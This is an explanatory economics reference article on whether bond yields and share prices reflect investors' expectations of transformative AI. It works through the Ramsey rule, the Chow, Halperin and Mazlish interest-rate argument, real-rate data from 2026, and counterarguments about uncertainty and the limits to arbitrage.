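# Whether financial markets price in the risks and transformative potential of advanced AI

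## How an asset price carries expectations about the future

An asset is a claim on future payments, and its price today depends on what buyers and sellers think those payments will be worth. Economists have long used prices to estimate what investors expect of inflation or company dividends. More recently, some have tried to do the same for artificial intelligence.

The leaders of several AI companies predict that their technology will transform the economy within years, while investors continue to lend to the US government for 30 years at a time. The government's 30-year bond yielded 5.295% a year on 23 November 2026 (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). That bond runs to 2056, long past the dates in the leaders' predictions. Anyone who trades it takes some view, if only implicitly, of what a dollar will be worth in a world that AI may have transformed or ended.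 The dispute is over whether an outsider can infer that view from the bond's price, and whether the view is sound.

Transformative AI is AI that changes living standards on the scale of the industrial revolution, or that threatens human survival. This definition combines two others. In an essay on AI and interest rates, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolutions. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, require a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk. Both define transformative AI by its effects. An AI system that matched human experts at every task would not count if household consumption stayed the same for a decade, for example because adoption was slow. Nor would a system that made its makers very rich but had little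 effect on everyone else, even though the makers' share prices would rise sharply. An AI timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, ideally with a probability for each year.

### Price as expected discounted payoff

The basic equation of asset pricing is short:

$$V = E[M \times Y]$$

*V* is the price today. *Y* is the payoff at some future date, measured in consumption (what the money will buy). *M* is the discount factor, which is what one unit of consumption at that date, in a given state of the world, is worth today. *E* is the expectation, the probability-weighted average over all possible futures. For an asset that pays out on many dates, an investor adds up the values of the separate payments. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the equation needs only a weak assumption, essentially that nobody can make a riskless profit out of nothing.

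*M* differs from one future to another. Suppose that in thirty years the world will be in one of two equally likely states. In the poor state people consume as much as they do today, and in the rich state they consume ten times as much, which requires growth of about 8% a year. Suppose also that a person with ten times the consumption values an extra unit one tenth as much, and that people have no other reason to prefer the present to the future.

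| State in thirty years | Consumption relative to today | Chance | Discount factor *M* | Price today of one unit paid only in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Rich | 10 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The two promises in the last column are equally likely to pay, but one costs ten times as much as the other. The cheaper one pays in the rich state, when people need money least.

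A safe bond pays one unit in both states, so it costs 0.55. If investors raise their estimate of the chance of the rich state to 80%, the bond's price falls to 0.28. Good news about growth makes a safe bond less valuable because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. Economists use the term consumption smoothing for the wish to avoid large differences between consumption now and later, and the standard formula linking interest rates to growth is based on it.

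*M* might also be exactly zero in some futures. Andrews and Farboodi give the examples of human extinction, after which no investor has any use for a payment, and abundance so complete that extra money is worth almost nothing. These outcomes lower a bond's price as well. If extinction has a 10% chance and the other two states have 45% each, the bond drops from 0.55 to 0.495. Raising the chance of the rich state from 50% to 56%, with no extinction risk, would lower the price by about the same amount, so nobody could tell from this bond's price alone whether investors feared extinction or expected to be richer.

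### Yields, real rates and TIPS

Bond traders usually talk about yields instead of prices. The yield is the annual return that a bond gives a buyer at today's price. For a bond that makes a single payment of one unit after *h* years, it is

$$y = V^{-1/h} - 1$$

so a price of 0.55 over thirty years means a yield of 2.0% a year, and a price of 0.28 means 4.3%. The lower the price, the higher the yield.

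Actual 30-year Treasury bonds also pay interest twice a year, but yield and price still move in opposite directions, and for long-term bonds like these a small change in yield means a large change in price. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026) lists a newly issued bond at 98 15/32 dollars per 100 dollars of face value on 13 November 2026, when it yielded 5.480%. Ten days later the yield was 5.295%, a fall of 18.5 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point), and the price was 101 6/32, a gain of about 2.8% for the bond's owner.

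These yields are nominal, meaning that the government promises a fixed number of dollars regardless of what a dollar will buy in 2056. The discount factor concerns consumption, so the argument about AI depends on the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. For most of history, economists could only estimate it by guessing how much inflation lenders had expected. Since the late 1990s, the United States has had a market measure in TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The Treasury raises the bond's principal in line with the Consumer Price Index and pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted amount (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). The index rose 3.8% between January and October 2026, from 325.252 to 337.511, which would turn 1,000 dollars of principal into roughly 1,038.

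On 3 December 2026 the 10-year TIPS yielded 2.95% and the ordinary 10-year note 5.08%. Lange reads the gap of 2.13 percentage points as the average inflation the market expects over the decade. This is close enough for most purposes, but the gap also includes some compensation to holders of ordinary notes for the risk of unexpected inflation, and it shifts when TIPS become harder to trade. Chow and colleagues admit similar flaws in inflation-linked yields but use these yields anyway because they consider statistical estimates of expected inflation worse.

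The 30-year real yield is also close to 3%. The St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) has it at 2.58% in December 2025 and 2.66% in April 2026. The market commentator Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, put it at about 2.95% on 24 September.

### Why a share is harder to read than a bond

It may seem odd to look for beliefs about AI in government bonds when shares in AI companies trade every day. The reason lies in the payoff. A safe bond pays one unit in every state, so *Y* drops out of the equation and the price is simply *E[M]*, the average discount factor. A share pays out of profits, which nobody knows in advance, and its price splits into two terms:

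$$E[M \times Y] = E[M] \times E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(M, Y)$$

The first term is the expected profit, discounted at the safe interest rate. The second term, the covariance, measures whether the share tends to pay more when consumption is scarce or when it is plentiful. Most shares pay more in good times, when *M* is low, so the covariance is negative and lowers the price.

If a share pays 4 units in the rich state and 1 in the poor state, and the two states are equally likely, its expected payoff is 2.5. The equation gives a price of 0.70, lower than the 1.375 we would get by discounting the expected payoff at the safe rate. At 0.70, the share returns an expected 4.3% a year, compared with the bond's 2.0%. The difference of 2.3 percentage points is the risk premium, the extra expected return that investors demand for holding a risky asset.

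If the good news again raises the chance of the rich state to 80%, the expected payoff rises from 2.5 to 3.4, but the share price falls from 0.70 to 0.52 because the higher interest rate outweighs the higher profits. If the company pays 20 units in the rich state instead of 4, its share price rises from 1.50 to 1.80. With these numbers, the news raises a share's price only if its payoff is more than ten times as large in the rich state as in the poor one, so the company has to outgrow consumption as a whole. Chow and colleagues argue more generally that AI that goes well for humanity could still lower share prices by raising the rate at which investors discount profits.

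When a share price moves on AI news, an observer cannot tell from the price alone whether expected profits, the interest rate, or the risk premium changed. Bonds are easier to interpret, but even the yield on a US Treasury bond reflects any doubts about the government's finances.

### Whose expectations end up in the price

Chow and colleagues suggest thinking of asset prices, crudely, as an average of investors' views weighted by wealth. Suppose the managers of a $900 million fund put the chance of the rich state at 10%, and a hundred enthusiasts with $1 million each put it at 60%. Counting the fund as one investor, the simple average is nearly 60%, but the average weighted by wealth is 15%. Investors with strong views about AI can therefore be numerous and right but still have little effect on the price of US government debt if they hold a small share of the wealth.

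Prices also weight beliefs by risk, and this distortion can be larger. In the example with even odds, a promise to pay only in the rich state costs 0.05 and a promise to pay in both states costs 0.55. Investors believe the rich state has a 50% chance, but the ratio of the two prices is only 9% because extra money is worth less to them in that state. The 9% is called a risk-neutral probability, which Chow and colleagues describe as an ordinary probability reweighted by marginal utility, or how much an extra unit of consumption would matter in each state. Any number taken directly from a price includes this weighting, so recovering investors' actual beliefs requires an assumption about how they value money in each future.

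### Testing whether a price is right

A belief recovered from a price under that assumption could still be mistaken. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already contain public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by trading on it. The argument for it is that investors have an incentive to trade on mispricing. If published evidence about AI showed that 30-year bonds were too expensive, investors who had read it would sell until the bonds were no longer overpriced, or until the costs and risks of the trade (the limits to arbitrage) stopped them. Chow and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a reasonable starting assumption, which seems about right. It describes what competition among traders tends to do, and it could fail in a particular case.

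The efficient-market hypothesis is hard to test because a researcher needs a model of the right price to show that the market's price is wrong. Every test of the market is therefore also a test of the model, and when the two disagree, the data do not show which is wrong. Eugene Fama, the economist who did the most to establish the hypothesis, also identified this difficulty, which is known as the joint-hypothesis problem.

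The two-state example shows how strongly the inferred probability depends on people's impatience, which economists have to assume because nobody can observe it directly. The safe bond costs 0.55 and yields 2.0%. An economist who assumes, as above, that people have no built-in preference for the present will infer that investors give the rich state a 50% chance. A second economist, who assumes that people discount the future by 1% a year out of impatience, will infer 29% from the same bond. A third, who assumes 2% a year, will infer less than 1%, because impatience then accounts for nearly the whole yield. If the true probability were 50%, the first economist would call the market efficient, and the third would conclude that it greatly underestimated the chance of the rich state.

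Something similar happened with US yields in 2026. Morningstar's figures have the 30-year nominal yield going from 4.632% in late February to 5.664% in early October, and commentators with the same data in front of them gave quite different explanations:

- Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, pointed to a measure on which expectations of stronger economic growth were the key driver.
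- Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked the rise in real borrowing costs to supply, as AI companies and governments sold more bonds.
- Strategists at the bank ING, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), traced about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, and considered inflation and government deficits the main causes.
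- Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blamed public debt.

Brooks proposed a test based on early November, when investors sold AI shares over worries about tighter permits and regulation for data centres. If AI companies' borrowing had been holding yields up, yields should have dropped that week, but they barely moved. This is evidence against the borrowing explanation, though a single week is limited evidence. It has less bearing on the growth explanation, because worries about permits need not change investors' expectations of how rich the country will be in 2050.

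Andrews and Farboodi use a much more careful method but run into the same problem. They find that Treasury yields tend to fall around the release of major AI models. In the standard economic model, this would mean investors had come to expect slower consumption growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. But in models where households cannot trade or insure every risk, the same fall is compatible with faster expected growth.

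Asset prices leave so much room for interpretation that people draw four different conclusions about AI from them. Some hold that markets expect no transformative AI soon, because long-term real interest rates are too low for investors to be counting on either runaway growth or extinction. Others accept that reading of the bond market and conclude that investors are underestimating AI, which would let anyone who knows better profit. People who look at shares tend to worry about the opposite, that prices already assume enormous AI profits. A fourth group thinks the question cannot be answered from prices, since no asset would be worth owning in the outcomes that matter most.

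## The case that markets expect no transformative AI soon

In January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, Chow and colleagues argued in their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that anyone who expected transformative AI soon was disagreeing with bond investors.

Chow and colleagues argue that people have little reason to save if they expect AI either to make them rich or to kill them. If many investors held either belief, few would lend, and governments would have to offer high real interest rates on long-term debt. Yet the US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, after averaging 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so buyers who hold it to maturity will get back roughly 30% of the purchasing power they lent. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors saw very little chance of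 transformative AI within ten years, and no particularly high chance within 30 to 50. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes much the same argument in an appendix, using interest rates and other asset prices.

### Growth and the interest rate

The essay contains one equation, which economists call the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

Here *r* is the real interest rate over some horizon, and *g* is the growth rate, strictly of consumption, over the same horizon. The parameter *ρ* (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future because they are impatient or might not live to see it, and *σ* (sigma) measures how strongly they want to smooth their consumption. The two-state example above used a *σ* of 1. With a *σ* of 2, a person with ten times the consumption would value an extra unit only one hundredth as much.

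Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year, has a *σ* of 1, and expects to consume 2% more next year will lend only at an interest rate of about 3%. The interest has to make up for their impatience and for the lower value of an extra unit of consumption when they are richer. If they expected to consume 30% more next year, they would want about 1.30 units back for each unit they lend, plus the 1% for impatience, so the rate would have to be about 31%.

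Chow and colleagues use these two cases as their main illustration. The 30% figure comes from the AI researcher Tom Davidson, who defines explosive growth as at least that much a year, a pace at which an economy doubles in under three years. Economists disagree about *σ*, but even a *σ* of 0.5 would imply a real interest rate of 16%, and a *σ* of 2 would imply 61%, while real rates in the essay's data never went above 5%.

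The argument works whether growth within the period speeds up gradually before advanced AI arrives or suddenly afterwards, because a buyer of a 30-year bond cares how rich people will be in 30 years.

### Extinction and the interest rate

To show that extinction risk also raises interest rates, Chow and colleagues imagine a person who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of being extinct next year and otherwise expects their income to stay the same. At an interest rate of zero, this person should borrow, because a $10 loan costs only $5 in expectation when there is a 50% chance that nobody will be around to repay it. The advantage disappears only when the rate reaches 100%, because the person then owes $20 if humanity survives, or $10 on average.

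For a smaller yearly risk *p*, the same reasoning gives a break-even rate of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 2% yearly risk of extinction adds about 2.04 percentage points to the interest rate. In the Ramsey rule, this risk is part of *ρ*, along with impatience.

Nobody has a good record of how the risk of human extinction has changed over time, so economists cannot check this against historical interest rates. Chow and colleagues turn instead to studies of people whose own life expectancy changed:

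- When a new AIDS therapy reached parts of Malawi, people there could expect to live longer, and they saved more and spent more on education.
- Other researchers in Malawi gave people more accurate information about life expectancy, which many had underestimated. Those people then invested more in crops and livestock.
- People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which lowers life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

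These studies are decent evidence that people invest less in a future they do not expect to see, but weaker evidence about bond prices. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that lower saving by some people need not raise the economy-wide interest rate. A fund manager with a vague worry about AI is also in a very different position from someone with a genetic diagnosis.

The argument also depends on the catastrophe killing everyone. If AI wrecked the economy but left most people alive, a safe bond would pay out when they needed the money most. Investors who feared that outcome would want more bonds, and real rates would fall.

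### From an AI timeline to an interest rate

The simple Ramsey rule assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. Chow and colleagues built a small model to allow for uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive and whether it will go well. In the model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that humanity goes extinct and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. The 15% was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy. Impatience is 1% and *σ* is 1, as before.

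They based the yearly chance of arrival on forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had compared trends in computing power with estimates of how much computation the human brain performs. They smoothed these forecasts into a 2% chance each year until 2030, 3% through 2036, and 4% through 2052, which gives a cumulative chance of about 45% by 2043.

With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8% for bonds of any length, the sum of 1% impatience and 1.8% growth. With Cotra's timelines, the 30-year rate is 5.9%. The actual rate at the time was 1.6%, so the model's rate was more than a percentage point too high even without AI. Chow and colleagues say this is a known fault of such simple models, partly because the models omit precautionary saving, and they ask readers to look at the 3.1-point difference between the two results instead of the level. When they added a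 20% chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053, which makes safe bonds more attractive, the effect of Cotra's timelines fell to 2.1 points.

More surprisingly, the model's 30-year rate depends little on how AI turns out. The rate is 5.8% if transformative AI is certain to go well and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone.

### Why the rise is close to the yearly chance

A bond that matures long after transformative AI arrives is worth very little whether the AI goes well or kills everyone. Suppose the AI arrives in ten years and goes well, and consumption then grows by 30% a year. After another 20 years, when the bond matures, consumption has grown by a factor of 1.3²⁰, or about 190. With a *σ* of 1, an extra unit of consumption is then worth about half a percent of what it was worth when the AI arrived. If the AI had killed everyone, the unit would be worth nothing. The difference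 hardly matters to today's buyer, since nearly all the bond's value comes from futures in which transformative AI has not arrived by the time the bond matures.

This gives a useful approximation. Let *p* be the yearly chance of transformative AI, *h* the number of years until the bond matures, and *r*₀ what the real rate would be if AI were out of the picture. The chance of reaching maturity without transformative AI is (1 − *p*)ʰ, so the price of the bond is roughly

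$$V \approx \left(\frac{1-p}{1+r_0}\right)^{h}$$

and its yield, by the formula given earlier, is

$$y \approx r_0 + p$$

In other words, the real yield rises by about the yearly chance of transformative AI.

The approximation ignores cases in which AI arrives shortly before the bond matures. Two years into an AI boom, people are only 1.69 times as rich as when it began, so they still value a bond payment. These cases raise the bond's price if AI goes well but not if it causes extinction, which explains the half-point gap between 5.8% and 6.3%.

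The table compares the approximation with the results Chow and colleagues report. The yearly chances are this reference's own calculation, averaged over 30 years.

| AI timeline | Average yearly chance | Rise in the 30-year real rate in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.2% | 1.1 points |
| About 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.3% | 3.1 points |
| 50% within ten years | 6.7% | 6.5 points |
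| 50% within five years | 12.9% | 13.0 points |

The fit is close enough that anyone can do the essay's main calculation without a spreadsheet. The main assumption is that bondholders share in the new wealth after a good transition, since otherwise the bond's payment would not become nearly worthless to them. Chow and colleagues consider whether a small elite might take most of the gains, but reply that asset prices mostly reflect the wishes of the wealthy anyway, and that the economy could not grow by 30% a year without widespread benefits. Some economists disagree. In the model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises to 11%.

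### What changed in the later versions

In November 2023 the essay became an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which gave the argument a more formal basis. The paper defines aligned transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction. The essay had asserted that every mainstream model links growth and mortality to real rates, and the paper goes through the main families of models, including those in which a single household stands for everyone, people cannot insure against every risk, or older and younger generations trade with each other. It also considers short-sighted households and new goods that would give rich people more to spend money on.

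The paper is clearer than the essay about time horizons. Over a few years, high real rates slow the economy, so high rates and low growth can go together. Over decades, expected growth influences interest rates instead, which is why the argument uses only long-term rates. Chow and colleagues also added evidence on growth and interest rates, including forecasts from 89 countries. The calculation with Cotra's timelines no longer has its own section in the paper's outline, so the well-known 5.9% figure belongs to the essay.

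The paper was still under revision in 2026. By March, when the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) was recorded, the paper's title ended in "Real Interest Rates" instead of "asset pricing". According to Andrews and Farboodi, the 2026 version still holds that faster growth and existential risk both raise real rates, but it also allows that rates may fall if AI makes people less certain about their future consumption and they save more as a precaution. They also say it finds that medium-term real rates are higher where forecasters expect faster growth and where faster growth follows.

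### Real rates since 2021

The essay set out to explain a very low long-term real rate, but the rate is no longer low. The 30-year real rate rose from −0.4% at the start of 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year, about its level before the pandemic. It reached 2.75% on 31 March 2026, when Halperin called it the highest in 20 or 25 years, and about 2.95% by late September. The 10-year real rate rose even more, from below −1% in March 2022 to 2.95% on 3 December 2026.

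We can use the approximation to infer what investors expect of AI from a 30-year real rate of 2.95%. The answer depends on *r*₀, the rate we would see if nobody expected transformative AI, and nobody can observe that rate. The following table, again this reference's own calculation, shows the results for three values of *r*₀, assuming that the yearly chance stays constant.

| Assumed real rate without transformative AI | Implied yearly chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 30 years |
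|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% (the model's figure) | 0.15% | 1.5% | 4% |
| 1.6% (end of 2022, close to the pre-pandemic level) | 1.35% | 13% | 34% |
| −0.4% (start of 2022) | 3.35% | 29% | 64% |

Taken literally, the model implies that investors in 2026 gave transformative AI almost no chance. But the 2.8% was much too high for 2022, and there is no good reason to think it has become accurate since. Most of the rise in real rates since January 2022 reversed their fall during the pandemic, so it is implausible to attribute the entire rise to AI. Doing so, however, gives almost exactly Cotra's timelines, which imply a 63% chance of transformative AI over 30 years. The level of the real rate in 2026 therefore cannot rule out those timelines without a further argument about what the rate would have been without expectations of transformative AI.

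The bond market is much harder to reconcile with shorter timelines. If investors saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, the real rate without AI would have to be nearly −4%, well below even that of the British bond of 2021. For a 50% chance within five years, it would have to be about −10%. If the Ramsey rule is roughly right, investors as a group do not hold either belief.

The pre-pandemic level is probably the most sensible of the three baselines. It leaves 1.35 percentage points to explain, and the implied 34% would be right only if expectations of transformative AI explained all 1.35 points.

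### What else could have raised real rates

Federal Reserve policy is an obvious possible explanation for higher real rates. The Fed raised its policy rate in September 2026, when the nominal 10-year Treasury yield was already over 5%, according to Fortune's *How Kevin Warsh's rate hike exposed a 2-speed U.S. economy* (2026). According to Brooks's *The Fed Is Making a Terrible Mistake* (November 2026), a drop in oil prices then lowered expected inflation, but the Fed kept signalling tight policy and nominal yields rose anyway, so the real rate rose sharply.

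This is a good explanation of a few weeks in autumn, but it is less convincing for the four-year rise in the 30-year rate. That rate is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over 30 years, plus a risk premium. If the Fed keeps short-term real rates two percentage points higher than usual for three years, the average rises by only 0.2 points. Monetary policy could explain a larger rise only if investors expected rates to stay high long after the current inflation, or if they now wanted a larger premium for holding long-term bonds. Chow and colleagues suggested that the rise during 2022 came from high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, which had raised both short-term real rates and the risk premium on long-term ones.

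The fear of inflation should matter less here, since the yields in question come from TIPS.

Many economists think heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies explains more of the rise. In the March interview, Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion and said the industry's demand for capital was probably already pushing up interest rates. In *Booms, Bombs and Bonds*, Krugman (2026) attributes the jump in rates since the start of the Iran War mainly to the AI investment boom and partly to the war's effect on inflation, though he calls this a best guess.

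AI investment can raise interest rates even if investors don't expect transformative AI. A company that borrows billions for data centres adds to the demand for loans and pushes up the interest rate, even if its lenders expect the economy of 2050 to look much like today's. The company presumably expects large profits, but those could come from selling software to other businesses without changing living standards very much. If AI companies' borrowing added half a percentage point to the real rate, putting that half point into the approximation would wrongly imply that investors see a 0.5% yearly chance of transformative AI.

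There is some evidence against all of these explanations. Many estimates put the natural rate, r\*, about one percentage point higher than in 2020. This is the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examined how markets moved around news about government finances, AI and monetary policy, and found that none of the three accounted for the increase. This should make people less confident in the usual explanations, but I don't think it refutes them. The method detects only what investors learn on the chosen dates, so it would miss most of the change if hundreds of small reports gradually led investors to expect more debt or faster growth.

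That leaves the possibility that investors do expect faster growth. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice-chair, said in February 2026 that a lasting increase in productivity growth would probably raise the neutral, or natural, rate, at least for a time, as The Star reported in *Fed sees AI lifting neutral interest rate* (2026). Stephen Miran, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, has gone further, arguing that real rates are high because rapid growth is coming. The economist Menzie Chinn doubts this in Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026), because the link between growth and real rates is hard to see in historical data.

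Even if Miran is right, the growth in question need not be transformative. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, which is the Ramsey rule with a *σ* of 1. On that rule, the whole 1.35-point rise in real rates above the pre-pandemic level would mean growth of about 3.2% a year instead of 1.8%. After 30 years the economy would be nearly 50% larger than it would otherwise have been, which would be a great success for economic policy but far short of another industrial revolution.

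Halperin thinks spending on AI is part of the reason real rates have risen, but he sees nothing close to what explosive growth would produce. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, asked for his view in September, after Nvidia's chief executive had announced that OpenAI's new model Astra amounted to artificial general intelligence. Real rates had by then risen three to four points since 2021. If investors believed the AI executives who talk about growth of 10% or more, Halperin said, real rates would be near 10%, and the effect would "swamp everything else".

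This claim is narrower than the one in the 2023 essay. In the March interview, Halperin had already conceded that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5%, which would be astounding for the United States. He considered a boom like that of the late 1990s quite plausible, and thought that full automation might bring much faster growth in about 20 years. But he thinks the bond market rules out growth of 10% to 30% in the near future.

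### Why trust the bond market

This evidence concerns what investors believe, and whether others should agree depends on how well investors forecast. Chow and colleagues call their argument the best evidence on AI timelines that does not require a detailed view of the technology, though they recommend treating it as one model among several. They trust the market mainly because investors could profit so much from correcting it. They roughly estimate that if long-term real rates should be three percentage points higher, investors could make about $1 trillion from the mispricing of US government bonds alone, and they doubt that professional investors would overlook so much money.

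They also give two examples of share prices revealing information before it was public. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, share prices seem to have pointed to the company responsible before anyone had published definitive information about the cause. When the US government announced its first hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461% while shares in the producers of other candidate metals had barely moved. He circulated a paper at RAND naming lithium as the bomb's secret ingredient, but RAND's leaders suppressed it, apparently because they knew he was right.

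Both cases are quite different from forecasting AI, because the cause of the explosion and the contents of the bomb were facts that some people were in a position to know. Engineers, suppliers and their friends could trade on what they knew, or investors could make an educated guess from the short list of companies involved. No one knows when transformative AI will arrive, so there is no equivalent secret for investors to trade on. Two successes are also weak evidence of how often markets get such things wrong, since nobody has counted the failures.

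How long an investor must wait to be proved right also matters. Someone who bought lithium shares in 1954 could expect the truth to come out fairly soon, but someone who bets against 30-year bonds because of AI may wait many years for other investors to agree. Some critics doubt that the bet could ever pay off. Chow and colleagues recognize that the evidence here is thin, and they call for research testing how well markets forecast over longer horizons.

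Halperin gave a more recent example in the March interview. In February 2026 an essay by Citrini, written as if from June 2028, described an economy in which AI had replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. The essay spread widely, and share prices fell at about the same time. Halperin took this as a sign of how far ahead investors look, but it could equally suggest that they don't look very far. The essay was speculation and contained no secret information, so if it did move prices, many investors had presumably not thought through the scenario before they read it.

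The doubts about long horizons apply much less to short timelines. If AI were going to transform the economy by 2031, much of the evidence would already be available in the abilities of current models and the revenues of the companies that sell them, and a trader who understood it would not have to wait long to profit. So a low real rate is fairly good evidence against transformative AI in the next five or ten years. It is much weaker evidence about 2050, partly because nobody has shown that bond traders can forecast technology that far ahead, and because the effect of a modest yearly chance of transformative AI on interest rates would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other things.

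## The case that markets underestimate AI

Real rates may also be low because investors are wrong about how soon transformative AI will arrive, a possibility that Chow and colleagues left open. If so, anyone who knows better can profit by betting that rates will rise.

The best-known investor to act on a view like this is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting AGI by 2027, and he started a hedge fund of the same name. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was about to happen. He has compared them to the people who took COVID-19 seriously in early 2020 (Goldman 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*). In his letter to investors of 24 November 2026, he forecasts superintelligence in 2028 and expects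 most of today's companies to lose their value before then (Dina 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*).

Anyone who believes that markets underestimate AI has to explain how so many well-paid professionals could make this mistake. Perhaps they cannot quantify AI's future effects, or perhaps the few who can are unable to move prices.

### Risk and uncertainty

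In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. People facing risk know the odds or can work them out, as a fire insurer does from the records of thousands of houses. Without such records, they face uncertainty, and two sensible people's estimates can differ by a factor of ten with no data to settle the matter. Transformative AI is a case of uncertainty. Its closest precedent, the industrial revolution, happened once, over generations, and inflation-linked bonds were not being traded at the time.

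An investor in this position might extrapolate from past growth, or consider several scenarios but leave out those too strange to model. Suppose a bond pays one unit of consumption in thirty years, and people value consumption as in the two-state example, with no impatience. Suppose also that an investor thinks transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving well before the bond pays, and otherwise considers growth of 1%, 2% and 3% equally likely. This investor should treat the bond as nearly worthless in the scenario where transformative AI arrives. The table compares this investor with two others.

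| How the investor values the bond | Price | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolates past growth of 2% | 0.55 | 2.0% |
| Averages growth of 1%, 2% and 3%, and leaves out AI | 0.57 | 1.9% |
| Gives AI its 20% and the other cases 80% | 0.45 | 2.7% |

The investor in the middle row may also believe that AI has a 20% chance of transforming the economy. Because there is no accepted figure for what a bond would be worth afterwards, the investor leaves that scenario out of the spreadsheet and pays 25% too much. An economist working backwards from that price would conclude that the investor saw no chance of AI transforming the economy.

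Critics of the 2023 essay put this point more bluntly, saying that bond traders had not assigned any probability to transformative AI, so bond prices could not reflect one. That was plausible in January 2023, but it is harder to believe of 2026, when bank strategists and the Fed's vice-chair publicly discuss AI's effect on interest rates. The effects they discuss are mostly modest, however.

McFee (2026), in *Macro Reality Check*, takes a position in between. McFee runs Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm that builds economic scenarios, assigns them probabilities and compares the result with market prices. This method can only check prices against scenarios that someone has specified. By that measure, prices in June 2026 looked reasonable for a range of assets. But McFee told an audience of insurers that investors had not fully priced in three slower changes, including AI, which make the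 world "harder to model, harder to hedge, and harder to price".

Investors who know all about AI could also pay prices that make them look uninformed, because many people dislike uncertainty itself. In an experiment Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, people can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or from an urn with an unknown mix of the two. Most prefer the first urn whichever colour they are betting on, which makes no sense if they are acting only on their best guess about the mix in the second.

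Economists often model this by assuming that people consider a range of probabilities and act on the one that is worst for them. Suppose a share pays 4 if AI succeeds and 1 if it doesn't. Ignoring discounting, an investor whose best guess is a 40% chance of success should pay 2.2. If the same investor thinks the chance could be anywhere from 20% to 60% and acts on the lowest figure, they should pay only 1.6.

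The same caution raises the price of a safe bond. The bond is most useful to people who stay poor, so a cautious buyer gives extra weight to the poor state. In the original two-state example, an investor who thought the chance of the rich state was between 30% and 70%, and planned for 30%, would pay 0.73 for the bond instead of 0.55 and accept a yield of about 1% instead of 2%. Dislike of uncertainty therefore lowers both AI share prices and real interest rates, as underestimating AI would.

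### Limits to arbitrage

If some investors leave AI out of their valuations, others should be able to profit by trading against them until prices are right. In 1997 the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why this often fails. Most professional traders invest other people's money, and their clients judge them mainly by recent results. If a wrong price moves even further from the right one, the trader shows a loss and clients withdraw money, so the trader has to close the position just when the trade has become more attractive.

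A bet against long-term Treasuries is very exposed to losses before yields rise. The trader borrows a bond, sells it, and must pay the bond's interest to its owner until the trade is over. If the yield on a 30-year bond falls from 4% to 3%, its price rises by about 20%. That would wipe out a trader who had put up $1 for every $5 of bonds sold, even if yields went to 8% two years later.

Investors who believe in short AI timelines also have little capital compared with this market, which is worth roughly $30 trillion. According to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), Aschenbrenner's fund had $45 billion of capital at its height, about 0.15% of the market's value. Such investors also have better uses for their money than selling bonds. Aschenbrenner bought shares in memory-chip makers and data-centre companies, which could multiply in value if he was right.

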